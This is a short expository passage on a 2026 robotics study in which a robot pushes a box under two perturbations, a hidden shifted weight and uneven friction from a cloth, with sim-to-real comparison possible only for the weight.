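Small physical experiments can fill part of this gap. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), a robot pushes a box to a target while the task, goal and planning method stay the same. One condition adds a hidden weight that shifts the box's centre of mass, and the other adds a visible cloth under half of the track, which makes the friction uneven. The researchers could not reproduce the uneven friction faithfully in their simulator, so they could compare simulation with the real robot only for the hidden weight.
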